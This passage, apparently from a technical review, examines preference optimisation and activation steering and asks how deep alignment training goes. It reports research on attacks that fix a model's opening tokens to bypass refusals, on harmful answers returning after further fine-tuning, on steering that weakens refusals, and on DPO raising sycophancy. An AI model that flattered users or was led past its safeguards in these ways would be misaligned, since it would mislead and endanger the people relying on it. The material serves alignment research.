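The data mix also reflects this division of labour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe, lists 2.1 million demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. One collection of ordinary chats supplies about 302,000 demonstrations and 30,000 pairs. The tool-use data has about 228,000 demonstrations and no pairs. Two collections of multi-turn conversations supply only pairs, 5,000 each.

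Few of these labels come directly from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the DPO data into three parts. One has 125,000 pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each answer, as described earlier. Another has 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. These two parts alone exceed the total in *Alignment Pretraining*, so the published accounts differ on the amount of data. The size rule presumably works because a larger model's answers tend to be better in many ways at once, without anyone having to specify those ways.

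Because nobody has to spell out what preference data should teach, it can also teach qualities that nobody wanted. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and remained high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training on only the size-labelled pairs, so judging the answers themselves did less harm here than relying on a proxy for their quality. Olmo 3 is therefore good evidence that training on comparisons adds something to training on demonstrations, but weak evidence for the value of human ratings.

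### BiPO and training a vector in both directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained steering vectors with a version of the DPO loss that they called bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). They were responding to a weakness in contrastive activation addition, which records activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. One of its questions offers a choice between secretly claiming buried gold and telling the authorities. When they appended the letter for claiming the gold and added the vector for wealth-seeking, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to write that it couldn't recommend claiming the gold. The activation at the letter may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will write next.

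BiPO uses complete answers instead of letters. For each question $q$, the data contain an answer $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and an answer $r_O$ that shows the opposite. The vector $v$ starts at zero. At each step, the algorithm draws a sign $d$, either +1 or −1, adds $dv$ to the activations at one layer and adjusts $v$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_T \mid q;\, dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid q)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_O \mid q;\, dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid q)} \right)$$

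The denominators are the probabilities without the vector, so the unsteered model is the reference. When $d = +1$, this is the DPO loss, except that it trains a vector instead of the model's weights. When $d = -1$, the two answers swap roles, so subtracting the vector has to make the opposite behaviour more likely.

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and adding $v$ raises the log-probability of the target answer by 2 and lowers that of the other by 3. The loss is 0.474, as in the earlier DPO example. If subtracting $v$ had exactly the same effect, the loss at $d = -1$ would be 0.974. If subtracting it instead lowered the target answer by 1 and raised the other by 1, the loss would be 0.598. Training therefore favours vectors that have opposite effects when added and subtracted. It also determines the sign of $v$, because the target is labelled in the data. The sign of a principal component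 or Clark's adapter has to be checked separately.

Cao and colleagues report that BiPO effectively steers personas, truthfulness, hallucination and jailbreak resistance, and that its vectors transfer to other models. One of the personas is power-seeking, for which the "preferred" answers are ones that few raters would prefer. Here the researchers use the loss only to specify a direction.

### RePS and the role of the rejected answer

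Wu and colleagues found that BiPO did badly when the target was something the model would hardly ever write. They tested it on AxBench, which requires a model to follow an instruction while working a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answer. They suspect the cause is BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model, which rewards staying close to probabilities that are already very low.

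Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), has separate terms for adding and removing a concept. If $y^c$ is the answer with the concept and $y$ the ordinary answer, the term for adding it is

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|} \log p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_v(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability under the steered model, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Dividing by length stops long answers from dominating. The weight $\beta^{+}$ is the unsteered model's log-probability for $y$ minus its log-probability for $y^c$, or 1, whichever is larger. If those log-probabilities are −80 and −120, $\beta^{+}$ is 40. Raising the steered answer's average log-probability per token by 0.1 then adds 4 to $\Delta^{+}$, while lowering the ordinary answer's by the same amount adds only 0.1. RePS therefore still partly depends on a reference model, because the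 unsteered model sets how much weight the unlikely answer gets, though it no longer limits how far the probabilities should move.

For removal, the method subtracts the activation's component along the vector wherever that component is positive, as AlignEZ does. A second term, $\Delta^{-}$, applies this edit and swaps the roles of the two answers. Training lowers $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$, with a random steering strength each time.

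Each concept had 72 training pairs, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contain the concept. Language-model judges gave each result three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores. Every method except prompting steers with a single vector. The vector in the "Demonstrations" column was trained only to make the desired answers more likely.

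| Model and layer | Prompt | Mean difference | BiPO | Demonstrations | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
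| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

Training the vector gives the largest gain. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the score rises from 0.297 for the untrained mean difference to 0.663 for a vector trained on demonstrations. Adding rejected answers and the RePS loss raises it to 0.756. In the two Gemma 3 models, RePS adds only 1% and 3% to the score from demonstrations. Wu and colleagues say RePS was consistently better across all three kinds of intervention they trained, but it scored below demonstrations in 2 of the 18 comparisons. BiPO scored below the untrained mean difference in three of the four settings that included both. AxBench rewards unusual content rather than the shifts of persona that Cao and colleagues mainly studied, so BiPO's low scores here don't refute their results.

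Prompting still beat RePS vectors in every setting but one. RePS vectors were more robust than prompting when users explicitly tried to override an instruction to avoid certain content. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector scored 0.870 on this test, while an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.427.

Other methods use preference data differently. Representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns activation patterns from preferred and dispreferred answers, then shifts the model's representations towards the preferred pattern. BiPO and RePS instead target the probabilities of answers. *YaPO* (2026) also trains its vectors on preferences, but in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features. It reports that this makes training converge better and steering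 more stable.

These results support preference losses more than preference data. The two answers in each RePS pair differ by a concept the researchers named in advance, and no one compared the answers. RePS therefore doesn't test whether steering vectors can learn the unnamed qualities that comparisons are meant to capture.

### MetaSteer and shifts that depend on context

A single vector can't respond to context, however well researchers train it. MetaSteer instead attaches low-rank adapters to the four matrices in each attention layer. Two produce the queries and keys, whose dot products determine how much one token attends to another. The other two produce the values that attention passes along and the layer's output. Each matrix $W$ becomes $W + \lambda A B^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

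The changes to the query and key matrices add the following amount to the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, z_i M z_j^\top$$

The vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations at the two tokens, $m$ is their length, and $M$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. This formula is for a single attention head and omits the adjustment for word order. Because the activations depend on the text, the same adapter changes attention by different amounts in different texts, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount everywhere.

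Jafari and colleagues trained one adapter per model with the standard DPO loss, on pairs that covered many concepts, and tested each adapter on new concepts without further training. On AxBench, the adapters scored between 1.51 and 1.62 across six models, compared with 0.97 to 1.53 for prompting. On a test of personality traits, the adapters and prompting scored nearly the same, with differences of at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on MMLU changed by less than a point in the models with reported results, but the adapters weakened refusals of harmful requests in some contexts.

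The AxBench scores aren't comparable across papers. For Gemma 2 2B, prompting scored 1.05 in this study and about 0.7 in Wu and colleagues' study. The judges also add uncertainty. In a separate check on that model, three language models acting as judges agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), but their alpha was only 0.33 on the outputs of the method labelled DPO.

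MetaSteer is hard to distinguish from preference optimisation. The adapter changes weights, the loss is DPO, and the concept's description is part of the model's input. One could equally describe it as a model that DPO has made better at following requests to include a concept. The feature it keeps from steering is the adjustable strength $\lambda$. Its success is evidence that preference training can learn behaviour that varies with context, but it is little evidence for fixed vectors.

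### One gradient step as a steering vector

The link between preference training and steering is exact in one simple case. Suppose a prompt $x$ has two possible next tokens, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and a rater prefers the first. Let $h$ be the activation that the model multiplies by its output matrix, and let $e_y$ be the row of that matrix for token $y$. The score of $y$ is the dot product $\langle h, e_y \rangle$, and its log-probability is that score minus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant cancels in the comparison:

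$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h,\, e_{y^+} - e_{y^-} \rangle$$

The gradient of this gap with respect to $h$ is $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. A step of size $\eta$ that widens the gap therefore replaces $h$ with $h + \eta\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$, which is the formula for steering with strength $\eta$. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) state this as a proposition in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, using the plain log-ratio as the objective. The DPO loss gives a step in the same direction, but multiplies its length by $\beta$ times the pair's weight, which is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the start of the earlier example.

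For instance, suppose the output vectors are (1, 0, 1) for the preferred token and (0, 1, 1) for the other, so their difference is (1, −1, 0). An activation of (1, 1, 1) gives both tokens a score of 2. A step of size 0.5 along the difference moves the activation to (1.5, 0.5, 1), where the scores are 2.5 and 1.5 and the preferred token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

The result is much narrower than the claim that preference training is steering. The direction depends on the two tokens, so preferring "Paris" to "Berlin" gives a different vector from preferring "Sorry" to "Sure". At earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the prompt, because it passes through all the later layers. Wolf and colleagues average over the dataset to get one vector per layer.

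Answers also have many tokens, and Jafari and colleagues note that the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first differ. After that, the model is processing two different texts, so the activations and constants differ and no longer cancel.

The most important limit is that training changes weights, while the proposition takes its step on the activation. Suppose the last matrix that contributes to $h$ is $W$, and its input for the training prompt is $a$. Writing $u$ for $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, one gradient step changes $W$ to $W + \eta\, u a^\top$. On a new prompt, where the input is $a'$, the activation shifts by

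$$\eta\, \langle a, a' \rangle\, u$$

The shift is large if the new input resembles the old one, zero if the two are at right angles, and reversed if their dot product is negative. After training on many pairs, the shift for each new prompt is a mixture of the directions $u$, weighted by the prompt's similarity to the training prompts. Even in this simplified case with one matrix, the effect of a weight update can depend on context, unlike that of a fixed vector.

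Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve a model's general abilities better than steering does, because fine-tuning takes many small steps that serve several behaviours at once, while steering takes one large step for a single behaviour and adds random noise to the others. They left a full analysis to future work.

### D-STEER and the claim that DPO is one vector

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that DPO as a whole amounts to adding roughly the same vector to every activation. It concludes that DPO teaches a model to behave as if it held certain values without believing in them. If this were right, the theoretical ability to respond to context would matter little in practice.

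One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two public preference datasets. For each held-out prompt, it measured the shift in final-layer activation by subtracting the original model's activation from the trained model's. It then averaged these shifts to get a vector $v^\star$. Most of the shifts had a cosine with $v^\star$ well above 0.9, so they were nearly parallel.

They also tried to reproduce and undo the effects of training. Adding a preference direction to the original model's activations improved the scores from a language-model judge and reduced toxicity, but at higher strengths the answers drifted away from the request. Subtracting $v^\star$ from the trained model's activations gradually reversed DPO's effects, and at full strength the model behaved almost as it had before training.

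The weight-update formula suggests one way the near-parallel shifts could arise. If a layer's inputs share a large component, every new prompt resembles the training prompts to a similar degree and receives a similar mixture of directions. But a cosine of 0.95 still leaves a perpendicular part about 31% as long as the shift, and that part could vary with context. Raina and colleagues don't compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, so the uniform shift may be a feature of fine-tuning in general.

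The reversal experiment subtracts the average shift from each prompt's final activation, so it tests how closely the individual shifts resemble the average, which the cosines had already measured. It can't show whether the computation leading to the final layer stayed the same. DPO left the output matrix frozen in these models, so subtracting a prompt's own shift would restore the original next-token probabilities exactly, whatever DPO had changed in the earlier layers.

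In another test, Raina and colleagues computed the DPO gradient at many points around one activation and found that the gradients all pointed the same way. This result follows from algebra alone, because for a fixed pair of tokens the gradient is always a multiple of the same difference vector.

Jafari and colleagues, who otherwise build on D-STEER, say that the identity doesn't imply a common direction across examples when the tokens vary. Deriving one also requires approximating the model as linear around its current state. They add that a fixed direction can't represent arbitrary behaviour that depends on context. Their own adapter supports this, since it was also trained with DPO but shifted activations differently for different concepts. The uniform shift in D-STEER may therefore come more from its two datasets, which mostly reward general helpfulness and harmlessness, than from the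 loss function.

Sources also disagree about where the change occurs. Raina and colleagues place it mainly in the last few layers, while a LessWrong post, *alignment may be localized*, reports that the effect of preference training in one model was concentrated in a few middle layers. The measurements in D-STEER describe the final activation, where the model chooses its next word, and none of them test what the model represents as true or valuable.

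Even if a single vector did capture most of DPO's effect, it wouldn't remove the need for preference training. Raina and colleagues obtained $v^\star$ by comparing a model with its DPO-trained version, so they had to run DPO first.

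## How deep the changes made by preference optimisation go

D-STEER claims that DPO changes what a model does but not what it values. This is a version of the common criticism that preference training only affects the surface. The essay *Structural Failures in Artificial Alignment* states the criticism without qualification, calling post-training a "fragile, superficial behavioral wrapper". It treats recent research as conclusive, but the findings are more divided, partly because different studies test different senses of depth.

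### DPO and toxic neurons

The best-known mechanistic evidence for the charge comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each layer's MLP. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

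$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation entering the MLP, and $g$ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into negative numbers close to zero.

The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

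They then applied DPO, using training pairs in which the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the dispreferred text was a continuation steered towards toxicity using the probe. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Like every other parameter, they had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO.

Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had made the toxic neurons less active. Most of the earlier neurons have slightly negative activations on these prompts, so changing their value vectors in one direction pushes the residual stream slightly in the other. These pushes add up to an offset. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 1, 1) and a toxic neuron's key is (1, 0, 1), so their dot product is 2. An offset of (−0.9, 0, −0.9) lowers it to 0.2, and the neuron now adds very little of its value vector, even though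 its key and value vectors are unchanged.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capacity for toxic text without removing it. They showed that a small edit to the trained model's weights, which strengthened the toxic neurons, brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. The capacity was therefore still there, but the result doesn't show that DPO worked by making those neurons less active, because strengthening them could overwhelm whatever else DPO had changed.

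Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on four models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If the toxic neurons explain the effect, patching them this way should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. The scores below come from a different toxicity classifier, so the GPT-2 figures differ from those above.

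| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| After patching every neuron that DPO moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts across roughly half of all MLP neurons. Some toxic neurons became less active, while neurons that push away from toxicity became more active. The remaining neurons moved slightly towards toxicity, which probably explains why patching only the neurons that had moved away from it beat DPO in two of the four models. That result is less surprising because the researchers selected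 the neurons by the direction in which DPO had moved them.

Both teams found that DPO leaves the toxic neurons' value vectors almost unchanged, but they disagree about whether DPO works mainly by quietening those neurons. Yang and colleagues' reanalysis is more convincing because they intervened on the proposed cause and included Lee and colleagues' own model in their tests. They also matched or beat DPO without training, by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, although the resulting text overlapped less with real Wikipedia continuations than text generated after DPO.

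Because the changes are spread thinly, Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. Their patches don't test this, and a change spread over 100,000 neurons could equally be harder to undo than a change to a few. Both studies also examine only toxicity, using training pairs built to contrast toxic with non-toxic text, so DPO on a broad mixture of requests may work differently.

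### Partisan representations in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in political opinions by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta post-trained the Instruct version with repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (training on the best of several generated answers) and DPO, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO. It also isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, although the essay quoted earlier attributes the result to RLHF.

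Tam used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to get a direction at layer 18 that separates Republican from Democratic text. On 84 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would", the base model's scores along this direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, while the Instruct model's ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388. The generated text also differed, with the base model writing that Medicare for All would be a disaster and the Instruct model describing the proposal.

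Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features and found five that respond to recognisable political themes, such as attacks on President Biden. These features were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model. When Tam added individual feature directions to the activations, the base model's text shifted towards the corresponding themes. With the anti-Biden direction added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally.

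Tam concludes that post-training leaves partisan representations intact but cuts their causal connection to the text. The steering results are the best evidence that this connection is cut, and they fit Clark's tentative finding that Olmo 3 became harder to steer after DPO. But if later layers respond differently to the same added vector, post-training has changed part of the computation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a wrapper around an unchanged model.

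The word "cuts" is also too strong. In earlier work, Tam steered the Instruct model along the full partisan direction and changed its stances. At the highest strength in the new study, the full direction moves the partisan score by 12 points, compared with at most 1.46 for any single feature. The Instruct model may just need stronger steering.

The evidence that the representations are intact is weaker. The probe came from the Instruct model, and Tam warns against interpreting the base model's scores on it as partisan. Tam also notes that steering moved the score by the same amount in both models, but this would happen whatever the models had learned, because adding $\alpha d$ to any activation changes its dot product with the probe by $\alpha$ times the dot product of $d$ and the probe.

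The score also mixes politics with style. The Instruct model's average was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. The largest contribution came from a feature that responded to numbered lists and formal citations, which were more common in Republican tweets. If the Instruct model received the prompts in its chat format, as its replies suggest, the format could also explain some of the narrowing, because the text just before the answer would be the same every time.

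### The first tokens of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. A base model given the opening words of a refusal will often continue refusing, so safety training may need to do little more than make the model begin with those words. This also leaves the model vulnerable, because if an attack gets it past the opening without a refusal, the training does little to make it refuse later.

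*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the divergence $D_t$ between the post-trained and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on, so post-training still changed the model's predictions for later tokens, but by less. Poor training may not explain all of the fall. Once an answer is under way, grammar and topic leave fewer plausible next words, so two competent models will tend to agree more.

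Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use this predictability to explain why training has most of its effect on the opening. A model gives each possible next token $y$ a score $z_y$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_y$. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y$$

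Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a reply. The derivative of the word's log-probability with respect to its score is then 0.95. Ten words into a refusal, the model may already give the correct next word a probability of 0.99, which makes the derivative only 0.01. If both words have equal weight in the loss, the gradient on the first word's score is 95 times as large as on the later one's.

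The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are both built from token-level terms like these, so both concentrate on the opening of the answer. This is also true for DPO's dispreferred answers, because once a harmful answer is under way, its next words are easy to predict and the loss at first does little to make them less likely.

To prove a general result, Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position $t_c$ the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the next-token distribution at these positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about $0.14C$. They then show that the predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's over many updates, as long as the total distance the weights move is limited.

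Real models fit the assumption loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rises sharply after the opening. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language, but they are far from 0.99. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, so it no longer implies that later gradients are small. The result also relies on a limit on total distance, so longer or stronger training could fall outside it. The derivation gives a good reason for the opening to change first, but it doesn't show that later tokens must stay the same.

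Bach and colleagues instead suggest that early tokens receive more of the gradient because every later prediction depends on them. They tested this explanation less thoroughly than their remedy, which penalises tokens during generation if the base model prefers them more strongly than the post-trained model does. The remedy cut the success rate of an attack that fixes the first four tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Steering later tokens away from the base model's preferences evidently makes a model more robust, regardless of why the effect of training fades in those tokens.

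### Changing the DPO schedule

A change to the training schedule would probably not help much if the concentration on early tokens were unavoidable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the DPO loss but presented the pairs in order of difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B without built-in refusals.

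Training has three stages, each with harder pairs than the last. Within a stage, the pool of available pairs grows roughly with the square root of time, so about half are available after a quarter of the stage. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

To measure how far into an answer the effect of training extended, the researchers took 200 unsafe answers and calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token. The total reduction over the first 128 tokens was about three times as large with the new schedule as with standard DPO. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 2.7 times as large (9.0 compared with 3.3).

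The drop of 3.3 under standard DPO makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even the ordinary schedule had a considerable effect well beyond the opening. The new schedule increased suppression by a similar factor in the later part of the answer as overall, so it seems to have strengthened the change everywhere more than it moved the change towards later tokens.

Replacing the reference model is a likely reason. A DPO pair's weight in the update starts at 0.5 and falls as the pair becomes well separated. A new reference resets the measured gap to zero and the weight to 0.5, so training can push in the same direction again. Kumar and colleagues saw the model's preference for safe answers jump at the start of new stages. All their methods used $\beta = 0.1$, so the results don't show whether standard DPO with a weaker pull towards the reference would do as well.

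The stronger change reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores for general abilities differed from those of standard DPO by about 3 points at most, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests. The experiments trained only small LoRA matrices in models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning could produce different results.

The training examples also affect how deep the changes go. Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Lyu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training in Llama 2 7B Chat. An attack that fixed the first 100 tokens of the answer succeeded 84.3% of the time after ordinary training and 20.9% after the modified training. Both versions used supervised fine-tuning, so this is evidence about the examples and not about preference losses. Together with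 the curriculum result, it suggests that the changes are shallow partly because of how the training is set up.

Training on preference datasets can also reinforce unsafe answers. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used dataset, were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two answers. They removed pairs with unsafe preferred answers before training with any of the methods they compared.

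### New requests and conflicts between values

The same experiments give direct evidence of transfer. On three sets of harmful prompts that differed from the training data, the models gave harmful answers 85% of the time before training, 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% with the new schedule. Transfer was less complete for kinds of harm that were rare in training. After standard DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% for rare kinds and 16.5% for common ones. With the new schedule, the rates were 7.5% and 4.4%.

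Preference training therefore taught these models more than a list of forbidden requests. But recognising a new type of harmful request is easier than resolving a conflict between values, and a model can refuse in both cases without weighing one value against another.

The Deep Value Benchmark (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) tests whether models generalise from values or from superficial features. It shows a model a user's choices, in which a value always appears with the same superficial feature. For example, the user consistently prefers formally worded options that avoid harm to informally worded options that promote justice. The model must then choose between an informally worded option that avoids harm and a formally worded one that promotes justice. The deep value generalisation rate is the proportion of such choices in which the model follows the value. Across nine models, the rate averaged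 0.30, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the models usually followed the superficial feature.

The benchmark tests in-context learning, with the user's choices in the prompt and the model's weights unchanged, so a low score doesn't show that RLHF or DPO produces shallow preferences. Following the style is also not clearly a mistake, because the examples fit both readings equally well and some users do care about formality. Preference datasets contain the same kind of ambiguity, though. Training a model on the benchmark's choices with DPO and then running the same test would address the question more directly.

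In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that preference training reinforces shallow behavioural dispositions and doesn't give the model a capacity for normative deliberation. Developers use this training to instil norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which can conflict. Many attacks exploit these conflicts, for instance by presenting a harmful request as one that helpfulness requires the model to answer. People can notice such a conflict and reason about which norm should take priority, which makes them more resistant to manipulation. Millière argues that language models, including recent reasoning models, have no robust capacity to do this.

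A defender of preference training can reply that a model's failures don't show that it lacks the capacity to deliberate. Manipulation works on people too, and we don't conclude that they can't deliberate. A model might reason correctly about a conflict in one context and fail to apply the same reasoning in another. Raters could also compare answers to hard conflicts, so that training covers the cases Millière describes. Millière could answer that this would only add more dispositions. The transfer test described earlier, which uses value conflicts absent from training, could help decide between these views if researchers also checked that the model's reasoning affects its answer.

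The argument also applies to methods that don't use preference labels. Neither a steering vector for honesty nor a loss that rewards consistent answers determines when a model should prioritise confidentiality.

### Reversion under further training

Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, report that aligned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when training continues, which they call elasticity. They treat training as data compression and argue that further training should damage what a model learned from alignment data far more than what it learned in pretraining, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger. In their experiments, the aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

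Further training can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters on an artificial world of drugs and health effects. The models learned to answer ordinary medical questions and to refuse requests for a drug that would hurt someone. One model's pretraining text included statements that a drug leads to a harm, such as heart failure, but none that started from the harm and named a drug that causes it. This model refused direct harmful requests after fine-tuning, but after more fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful requests succeeded 43.2% of the time. The model could apparently work backwards from the statements it had seen, so leaving out the harmful text had not removed its ability to name a harmful drug.

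The rate fell to 2.2% when the researchers inserted short safety judgements throughout the pretraining and fine-tuning text. This suggests that a behaviour lasts longer if training includes it from the start. But the refusals came from supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how durable the effects of preference training are.

Some effects of preference training last through later stages, such as the increase in sycophancy in Olmo 3 described in the previous section. Later rewards may have helped maintain that increase, so this isn't a clean test of persistence either. Still, it suggests that not everything DPO adds disappears as soon as training moves on to another goal.

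### Which senses of "shallow" the evidence supports

The support for the charge differs by sense and by model, and several popular conclusions go beyond the experiments.

| Sense of "shallow" | Supported by experiments | Models | Inferred or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying computation | DPO leaves toxic neurons in place and shifts activity across the network | GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B | That values or harmful abilities in general sit behind a thin mask |
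| Reach into the answer | Post-training changes the opening tokens most | Llama 3.1 8B and other safety-trained chat models | That DPO can't change later tokens, which the curriculum results contradict |
| New situations | Standard DPO protects less well against kinds of harm that are rare in training | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B, Yi 1.5 9B | That preference training teaches style instead of values |
| Persistence | Further training can weaken aligned behaviour | Ji and colleagues' aligned models, and a 135-million-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning | That preference training fades faster than other fine-tuning |

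## How deep steering goes, and how its effect can be made to last

Steering a model's internal activations doesn't necessarily change the model more deeply than preference training does, because where a method acts doesn't determine how deep its effect goes. A vector added at layer 15 might change how the model weighs honesty against flattery, or it might only make honest-sounding words more likely at the output, and the text could look the same in both cases. A vector added at every token can affect the whole answer, but the evidence on whether it changes the underlying computation is mixed.

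### How a vector's effect travels through the model

In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied which components carry the effect of steering vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In Gemma and Llama, they compared three vectors that act at the same layer. The first was a mean difference. They trained the second with the ordinary next-token loss on answers that show the target behaviour, and the third with a preference loss on pairs of answers that differ only in that behaviour.

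The model processes the same text with and without the steering vector, so the two runs differ only from the steered layer onwards. For each connection between two components, the researchers estimate how much the model's choice of next word would change if only that connection had its steered value. They group the most important connections into a circuit. Then they steer the model again, hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and measure how much of the steering effect remains.

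Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the mean-difference vector's effect, and the remaining connections recovered almost none of it. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the other two. The vectors were much less alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Training a vector on preferences may make it steer the model more effectively, but in this case it worked through largely the same parts of the model as a simple mean difference.

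The effect passed mainly through the MLPs and the attention values, and hardly at all through the queries and keys, which set the attention scores. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across the three models. A short calculation shows what a vector $s$ does to an attention head in that case. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices, then

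$$\sum_j A_{ij} W (h_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j A_{ij} W h_j + \alpha W s$$

Leaving aside the normalisation step, the steering vector contributes $\alpha W s$ at every token regardless of the text, because the attention weights add up to one. Cheng and colleagues found that decomposing this contribution often revealed recognisable concepts even when decomposing the steering vector itself did not. They could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

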